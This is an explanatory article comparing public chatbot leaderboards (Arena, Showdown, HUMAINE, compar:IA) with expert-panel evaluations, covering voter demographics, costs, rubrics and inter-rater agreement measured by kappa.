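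The launch post, *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), gives some results by group. OpenAI's models led in Europe and among people aged 30 to 50. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tied for first on the other continents and among people under 30. Google's Gemini also tied for first with them in Africa, in Oceania and among people over 50.

These differences may be smaller than they look. Showdown treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, and small groups have wide intervals. Africa had 8.6% of the voters and Oceania 2.1%, so Gemini may have tied for the lead there only because there were too few votes to separate the models. The result for people over 50 is more believable because HUMAINE also found that Gemini did better with older people.

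*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences for models also vary with the voter's profession. Allowing for this improved predictions of about 108,000 votes, even after controlling for the topic of the prompt. The evidence is strong, with a test statistic of 305 when chance alone would give about 209, but the effect is small. The improvement is about 0.002 bits per vote, and chance would account for two thirds of it. Some of the rest may come from the prompts, because experts ask harder questions within the same topic. In coding battles, software engineers favored the Claude 4.5 models more than other voters did.

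GPT-5 ranked much lower on Showdown than on Arena, where it had entered the text board in first place in August 2025. That autumn, Scale AI's Showdown ranked it 14th, 19th or 21st among 22 entries, with lower ranks when it did more reasoning before answering. GPT-5 Chat, a version tuned for conversation, tied for first on Showdown. GPT-5 also ranked low on HUMAINE, where it was 42nd of 54 models in July 2026.

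The difference is probably only partly due to Arena's visitors asking more technical questions. Coding made up 12% of prompts on Showdown and 26% on Arena in 2025, and under 3% of HUMAINE's conversations asked for technical help. But Scale AI found that GPT-5 did little or no better on coding prompts than on others.

Style control can also change the order more than any of these differences between voters does. In the same ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first without style control and came 12th with it. HUMAINE doesn't correct for style, which may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Pro did so well there.

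### A public arena in French

The French government's arena falls between Arena and a panel. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened it in October 2024 to collect French conversations for research and training. By February 2026, it had received more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French. The arena has no commercial stake in the ranking, and it publishes its votes and conversations, except for about 5% that seem to contain personal data.

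Its voters are still self-selected, and the site asks them nothing about themselves. That protects their privacy and lets anyone start immediately, but *compar:IA* acknowledges that it rules out reweighting. A prompt in French could come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, so even nationality is unknown. People may also avoid asking about confidential work because the site might publish their prompts.

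The lack of information about voters could soon matter more. A national digital-skills program has added the arena to its AI course, and *compar:IA* expects more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026. If one in ten of them voted once, they would add 150,000 votes, more than half as many as the arena collected in its first 16 months. The ranking could then change because the voters had become younger, and nobody could tell from the data that this was the reason. The operators are considering optional questions about users' backgrounds, which would help if enough people answered them.

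### What a panel costs

HUMAINE pays participants £9 an hour, and the median task takes about 15 minutes, so a comparison costs about £2.25 before fees. At that rate, its 24,000 conversations would have cost roughly £54,000, and matching the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text board would cost about £21 million. A panel doesn't need that many comparisons to describe the public's overall preferences, but ranking models separately for small groups requires a lot of them.

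Payment also changes why people take part. A paid participant with fifteen minutes to fill may ask about a holiday they will never take, and has little reason to care whether the advice works. Showdown largely avoids this problem because its comparisons appear in the middle of chats that people started for their own reasons.

An experiment by Scale AI suggests that results don't always depend on the setting. The company asked people to write prompts to test GPT-5 against 12 other models. In 846 of these comparisons, GPT-5 lost most of its matchups with 11 of the 12, which is consistent with its poor results in ordinary chats. But the experiment focused on one model, and the volunteers' chats and the test prompts both came from people connected with Scale AI.

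Panels don't remove commercial interests either. Prolific sells access to participants and Scale AI sells data made by people, and Sacra counts both as part of the market for human training data. Both benefit if AI companies decide that Arena's unpaid visitors aren't good enough. Prolific has released its data, so outsiders can check the analysis. Scale AI promises never to share the votes behind its Showdown ranking, and to wait at least 60 days before sharing similar data. These limits make it harder for developers to train on the voters' preferences, but they also prevent outsiders from recomputing the scores.

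### The top or the middle?

In HUMAINE, the rankings probably differ between demographic groups mostly in the middle of the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear lead in the first edition, but many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste could move them several places. The main exception was at the top, where young Americans preferred Magistral Medium.

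Ranks in the middle of the HUMAINE leaderboard are uncertain, as OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models show. More than 2,000 people tested them within a day of their release in July 2026, and *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that they entered at 27th, 36th and 38th of 54. Each model had about 1,100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 20 points on Arena's scale. Bhatia advises reading 27th place as "somewhere in the twenties". Two of the models ranked about three places higher with Americans than with Britons, a difference well within that uncertainty.

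The newcomers did not change the top of HUMAINE, where Google's best models and Claude Fable 5 ranked well ahead of them. Claude Fable 5 and Google's models also alternated at the top of Arena that autumn. The two lists are months apart and include different models, but nothing in them suggests that a representative panel would replace the leaders on Arena's text board.

Showdown is harder to reconcile with HUMAINE. In late May 2026, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Claude Opus 4.6, two versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Chat as tied for first on Showdown. Six weeks later, GPT-5.2 Chat was 11th on HUMAINE, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly weaker than the model in 27th place. These gaps are much larger than the average shift of 2.8 places between HUMAINE's age groups. The two leaderboards differ in their voters, prompts and treatment of style, so nobody can yet say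 how much of the disagreement is demographic. Reweighting Showdown's votes to match HUMAINE's population, and applying the same style correction to both, would help answer this.

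## Expert panels

An expert panel consists of people who can check an answer, such as doctors for medical questions or lawyers for contracts. It doesn't try to represent the public, unlike a panel that matches the public and shares its blind spots. Experts usually spend more time on each answer than casual voters do. Many also work from a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, with points for each item.

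### Rubrics and pairwise choices

Suppose someone taking a blood thinner asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. A rubric might give five points for warning about bleeding and two for suggesting a safer painkiller. An answer that suggests paracetamol but doesn't mention bleeding scores two out of seven, and an answer that does neither scores zero. In a battle, the first answer would win unless the voter chose "both are bad", and a win would not show that both answers had left out the most important point.

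Graders using a rubric can give credit only for what its writers thought to include. If no item covers kidney disease, an answer gets no credit for a sensible question about it. Graders also have to decide whether a vague sentence counts as a warning.

*JudgmentBench* had attorneys judge answers at three intended levels of quality. Their pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with only 0.15 for their rubric scores, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers. The better answers were also longer, so a preference for length could have produced much of the 0.91. The rubrics came from an existing benchmark and may not have covered the differences between the three levels.

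Medical evidence, however, suggests that surface features can also influence experts' pairwise choices. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 pairwise choices between answers from 13 models. Clinicians on the same platform also rated answers on several written criteria. Surface features explained slightly more of the variation in the pairwise choices than differences in ratings on the safety-critical criteria did. Since clinicians gave the ratings, the problem was probably not a lack of medical knowledge. A doctor choosing the better of two answers may not look for a dangerous omission unless specifically asked to.

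The two findings are compatible, because comparing whole answers can capture qualities that are hard to write down in advance, while a rubric makes the grader look for specific dangers. The clinical researchers combined both kinds of judgment into an adjusted ranking and recommend reporting the rate of safety-critical failures separately.

### Students, doctors and a rubric with thirty items

An early expert panel judged answers for MT-Bench in 2023. Its 58 members, mostly graduate students who knew the subject of the question, gave LMSYS 3,355 pairwise judgments, or about 42 per question. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often. High agreement was fairly easy to reach because the models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA 13B. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the ranking was also hard to overturn, perhaps for the same reason.

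*MedArena* (2026) is closer to Arena's design, but its voters are clinicians. They type their own medical questions, read two anonymous answers, and choose one, a tie or neither, and they can give a reason. Most of their questions went beyond medical knowledge and finding evidence to choosing treatments, reasoning about cases, writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. A test made only of exam questions would miss much of this work.

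MedArena uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank ten models, but it has few votes. One model from Perplexity scored 1021, with an interval from 983 to 1064, which corresponds to roughly 300 votes. The top fifteen models on the text board that Arena published on 22 November 2026 were within 34 points of each other, so a panel of this size couldn't show whether doctors would rank them differently.

Grading with rubrics takes even more work from each expert. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a group of 90 doctors graded 11 models on 250 clinical cases, making up to 30 yes-or-no decisions about each answer, or up to 82,500 in total. A separate group of 45 doctors graded the same models with the same rubrics. Even among doctors, "experts" can have quite different levels of experience. In the larger group, 80 of the 90 doctors were residents, who are still training in their specialty, while the smaller group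 had no residents.

### How often experts agree

As in the 2024 fact-check of Arena battles, raw agreement rates can make experts look more consistent than they are. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked models' answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but only 13.6% of its answers were correct, so chance alone would have produced about 76.5% agreement. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts chance agreement:

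κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. The physicians averaged 0.61 across five models.

How much experts agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *MATRI* (2026), three maternal-health professionals assessed a chatbot's answers and agreed moderately about correctness but hardly at all about how well the answers communicated. The table combines slightly different versions of kappa and related measures, so only large differences between its values are meaningful.

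| What the experts judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Correctness of answers to German clinical questions | 0.61 |
| Quality of answers to Swiss law exams | 0.49 |
| Correctness of maternal-health answers | 0.45 |
| Fit of maternal-health answers to local conditions | 0.37 |
| Difficulty of the German clinical questions | 0.21 |
| Communication quality of maternal-health answers | 0.14 |

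The maternal-health figures come from only 59 answers, and all three professionals rated just 18 of them. Kappa can also be low when nearly every answer deserves the same mark. Still, it would be unwise to treat one expert's opinion of an answer's tone as a professional finding.

Experts may agree more when they are asked smaller questions. In one legal study that *SoK* covers, agreement about correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when the experts judged an answer's individual legal points. Random disagreement averages out over many judgments, as it does with votes. But if experts disagree about what a good answer is, a panel's ranking depends on which experts the organizers recruit.

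Developers can save experts' time by having a language model apply the rubric. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested this on five clinical tasks. On one set of cases, Claude agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. But no model matched the physicians' agreement on all five tasks without further adaptation. GPT-5 was the most lenient of three leading judges on one task, but on another its scores averaged 59%, compared with 74% for physicians. A fixed correction for harshness would therefore make some of its scores less accurate.

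### Arena's Expert leaderboard

Arena has tried to get closer to expert judgment without recruiting experts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early step, which used a language model to check prompts against seven criteria for difficulty. In November 2025, Arena added a stricter Expert category, which selects prompts that are specific and require deep reasoning. It also sorted prompts by occupation and launched eight occupational leaderboards, including one for medicine and one for law and government.

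LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Categories* explains how the platform has built such labels. Researchers define a category in written instructions, then have a strong model label 2,000 to 5,000 random battles. They may check these labels by hand before tuning a smaller model to reproduce them. The process classifies prompts and doesn't test voters' knowledge.

The Expert ranking can differ sharply from the general one. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the two for 139 models in December 2025, with style control applied to both:

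| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Based on general scores, Grok has a 50.7% chance of beating Claude, but on expert prompts Claude has a 64.7% chance of winning. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost 9. Extra reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.5 gained more without its thinking mode than with it.

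Arena calls the people who write these prompts "expert users" and attributes the sharper differences to experts' higher standards. That may be partly right, since someone who writes a detailed question about tax law often knows some tax law. But non-experts can submit detailed prompts too, as when a student pastes in an exam question or a patient copies a page of test results. Claude would also gain if it were better at difficult tasks, even if the same people voted on both sets of prompts.

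Even experts may not know the answers to the questions they ask on Arena. A cardiologist who asks about a rare drug interaction is probably asking because they are unsure, and they can vote without looking it up. An expert panel can instead give its cardiologists questions they know well, a reference answer, and time to check.

Scale AI comes closer to identifying expert voters by taking the most recent job title from each voter's résumé and sorting the titles into 12 professions. A job title is better evidence of expertise than the wording of a prompt, although voters may ask about subjects outside their profession.

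The missing information about voters also makes Arena's "both are bad" votes harder to interpret. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, Gostev (2026) examined around 40,000 expert prompts from battles between top-25 models. For software prompts, the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Results in medicine, finance and law improved less. Gostev suggests that developers may have put less training into those fields. Doctors and lawyers may be finding serious mistakes, or patients and clients may be rejecting answers that are correct but cautious.

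### The founders' case against relying on experts

Arena's founders considered using expert judges. Co-founder Ion Stoica said nearly all the experts they asked declined because they had no time, according to a ZDNet Korea article on a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester. The same article quotes Angelopoulos as saying that the world is turning against experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without a doctorate can hold valuable opinions. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), Arena's podcast with one of its investors, was billed as explaining why expert-only benchmarks were "no longer enough".

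The company has a commercial reason to take this view, because its business depends on unpaid votes from the public. But part of the argument is sound. A doctor can check whether a leaflet is accurate, but patients know better whether they understood it. A panel also grades only the tasks its organizers chose, while Arena's visitors bring requests that organizers might not think of.

Cost is a weaker objection to expert panels when only a few models need comparing. Doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates earn $50 to $100 an hour for evaluation work, according to Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters*. The graduate students who fact-checked Arena battles in 2024 took about four minutes each. Confirming a seven-point lead, like the one first place held over second on the text board in late November 2026, would take about 9,500 direct battles. At that pace, the work would take about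 630 hours and cost $32,000 to $63,000, before recruitment and other expenses. An AI company could easily afford this for an important release.

Covering all of Arena's text board would be much harder, because it lists 427 models and changes almost every week. Each subject also needs its own experts, since hiring a cardiologist doesn't help rank answers about contract law. Checking against a long rubric would probably take more than four minutes. Stoica's difficulty was finding willing people, and higher pay may solve that only in part.

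### Questions that expertise can settle

Expert judgment deserves the most weight when independent evidence can confirm it. A pharmacist can look up a dose, and a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists. Running a program gives better evidence than anyone's impression of the code, though a programmer may still need to decide which tests to run and whether the code is secure.

Experts can also recognize a question that makes no sense. Gostev built a test of about 155 such questions. One was how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. Recent Claude models usually objected, while the GPT and Gemini models he tested answered as if the questions made sense about half the time. An AI judge graded the answers, and Gostev read many of them himself. Someone who asked such a question in earnest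 wouldn't know it was meaningless, so they might well vote for the model that answered it.

Experts can settle much less when the choice is about tone, taste or politics. A comedian may know why a joke usually works, but can't overrule a person who didn't find it funny. An economist can estimate who would pay a new tax, but whether the tax is fair depends partly on values that economists don't all share. A midwife can explain the risks of a home birth, but can't say how much risk a particular woman ought to accept.

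Many prompts mix both kinds of question, so the same answer may need two kinds of judge. For a maternal-health chatbot, professionals could first reject answers that contain dangerous errors or leave out an urgent warning. Mothers could then choose among the remaining answers, since they know which explanation they can follow and which tone they want when they are worried.
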